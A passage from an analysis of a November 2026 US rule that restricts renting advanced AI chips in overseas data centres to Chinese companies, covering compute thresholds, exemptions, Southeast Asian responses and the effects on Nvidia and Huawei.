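| Remote access | Supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad, if the supplier knows it will provide significant computing power to Chinese companies | Commercial recommender systems, such as those of shops and social media |
| Five countries | Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Companies with headquarters or a parent in the United States, if the supplier reports the sale |
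| Chip production | The rule gives factories fewer ways to show that a processor is not a controlled AI chip, depending on where its designer is based | Designers on approved or authorised lists |

"Chinese companies" is shorthand for the companies covered by the first part of the rule, which are those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. A ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts as Chinese, even if ByteDance owns it through other subsidiaries.

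Computing power becomes "significant" above a total TPP of 12 million, Morrison Foerster explains. That is a low limit for a company that trains large models:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H200s

12,000,000 ÷ 54,000 ≈ 222 B300s

Three of Nvidia's 72-chip systems would fall just under the limit if they used B300s. A 200,000-chip cluster, the size Huawei's Liao Heng expects Chinese laboratories to need, would have a TPP of 1.6 billion, more than 130 times the limit. A start-up could still rent enough computing power to adapt an existing model or serve a modest number of customers. It could not get around the limit by splitting a large training job between sites, because the Bureau counts the combined computing power of data centres networked into one system.

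The Bureau still regulates the chip and has not declared that renting out a computer is an export, but it now makes the chip's use a condition of supplying it. This gives the Bureau considerable power over an operator that wants more chips, but less over one that already has all it needs. An operator that imported its chips for another purpose needs a licence to begin supplying Chinese companies. One that was already supplying them has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If it continues without one, it may face "future export restrictions".

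The Remote Access Security Act would go further by giving the Commerce Department clear authority over the rental service itself. That could matter most for data centres in the United States, since the November rule covers chips abroad.

The exemption for recommender systems will be difficult to police because an accelerator that recommends videos can also train a chatbot. The exemption covers TikTok's use of AI to choose the next video, so ByteDance will probably keep some of its overseas computing power. Operators will have to find out what their customers do with the chips as well as who owns those customers.

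The rule does not forbid all large rentals either. The Bureau will consider licences for remote access case by case, as it does for the H200, so the effect depends on how many it grants. Disagreements within the administration make that harder to predict. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which is an unusual statement for a department to make about its own regulation. Days earlier Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had complained that the Commerce Department was late in restricting sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick, the commerce secretary, may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China.

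Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "significant but contestable". Companies had relied for years on the Bureau's 2009 and 2014 opinions, and an attempt to punish them for doing so would probably be challenged in court.

### How the region and its customers responded

Malaysia had the most to lose, having drawn more than $34 billion of data centre investment, mainly from American and Chinese companies. People in the industry think it could become the world's second-largest data centre hub after Virginia. Its government said the country would not be used to get around export controls. On 13 November, three days before the new rule came out, it also promised to find out whether anyone had re-exported chips linked to a unit of Megaspeed, according to ServerNews, citing Reuters.

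Both statements were prudent. The Bureau says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that possible consequences include import restrictions and tougher chip licensing. A Malaysian minister who defended the rentals too strongly could risk the country's data centre business with American firms to protect its business with Chinese firms.

On 11 November, before the rule appeared, Garekar (2026) reported in *Data centres in S-E Asia could be the first to feel heat* that American analysts expected stricter checks on operators' chip purchases and on their rentals to Chinese companies. Sier found operators across the region already preparing for a crackdown.

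The rule lets an American cloud company go on importing Nvidia's chips into Malaysia without a licence if its supplier reports the sales, but a Malaysian competitor needs a licence for the same chips even if it has no Chinese customers. An operator can try to replace Chinese customers with American ones, and it may well find them because chips are so scarce. That will take longer for an operator that gets most of its business from ByteDance.

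Chinese companies were hurrying to book capacity before any new limits. Three people told Reuters that by 12 November some were asking data centre operators to reserve Nvidia capacity, and a major Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to do the same. Traders inside China were stockpiling restricted chips because they expected a wider campaign against smuggling. The rush suggests that buyers did not think Huawei could replace what they might lose.

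Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance began moving part of their Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers after the rule came out. By early December, they had not decided how much to move and were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule, according to a Reuters report cited in *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance Shift 2027 Nvidia Budgets to Homegrown Chips* (Faisal, 2026).

### Who benefits if the rentals stop

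Renting data centres abroad served Huang's purposes well because Nvidia sold its newest chips at full price, Chinese engineers kept writing for CUDA, and Huawei missed out on the orders. Nvidia did not need Beijing's permission for these sales, as it does for almost every sale inside China. If the main aim is to keep Chinese developers on American technology, the data centres in Malaysia probably did more to achieve it in 2026 than the H200 licences.

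But that success weakens Huang's claim that the controls drove Chinese developers away from Nvidia. If the biggest of those developers could rent Blackwells abroad, they still had a good way to keep using Nvidia's chips, and their spending on Chinese chips owes more to Beijing's preferences and to ordinary shortages than he acknowledges. Because Washington had not completely cut off China's supply, his prediction about what would happen if it did has not yet been fully tested.

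The rentals are an even bigger problem for people who want to deny China computing power. They had fought over exports of the H20 and the H200 while Chinese companies could train a model on better chips in Johor and send it to China in minutes. The Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies to have the equivalent of a million H100s abroad by the end of 2026, which would provide more computing power than all the Ascend chips Huawei was likely to make that year. Estimates that count only the chips inside China therefore overstate America's lead.

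Some of them might still prefer rentals to exports. The Chinese army could not seize a chip in Malaysia during a war, the chip's operator can see who is using it, and Washington can press that operator to cut a customer off. But these measures cannot recover a model that the customer has already downloaded, and a commercial contract does not rule out military work. Faisal, citing the New York Times, reports that Alibaba, one of the main users, helped set up an AI laboratory with ties to China's armed forces, and that researchers there have studied how to automate cyberattacks. This does not show that the laboratory used chips in Southeast Asia, but an operator would struggle to tell if it had.

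Closing the route would send more money to Huawei, as Huang would expect, but not many more chips at first. Suppose Chinese companies lose half of the million H100 equivalents and try to replace them with Ascend 950DTs, each with about half an H100's processing performance:

500,000 ÷ 0.505 ≈ 990,000 Ascends

That is about three years' supply at Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. At the September price of $35,000 each, the orders would be worth about $35 billion, enough to fund much research and persuade SMIC and CXMT that new factories would have customers. The buyers would be short of computing power for most of those three years. Supporters of the controls want such a shortage in the next few years, but the orders would also be evidence for Huang's warning about the years after that.

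Beijing has lost a convenient arrangement that let Chinese AI companies train on the best American chips without bringing them into the market it was reserving for Huawei. It could even direct companies to keep their licensed H200s outside mainland China. The November rule also confirms what Chinese officials have been telling those companies, that Washington can take away American chips at short notice, including chips that never entered China.

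If the Bureau licenses most existing customers under the rule, or accepts ByteDance's description of its work as recommending videos, the big Chinese companies will keep much of their access and have less reason to rewrite their software for Ascend. The first indication of how strictly the Bureau will apply the rule should come by 17 February, when operators that were already renting large numbers of chips to Chinese companies must have their licences.
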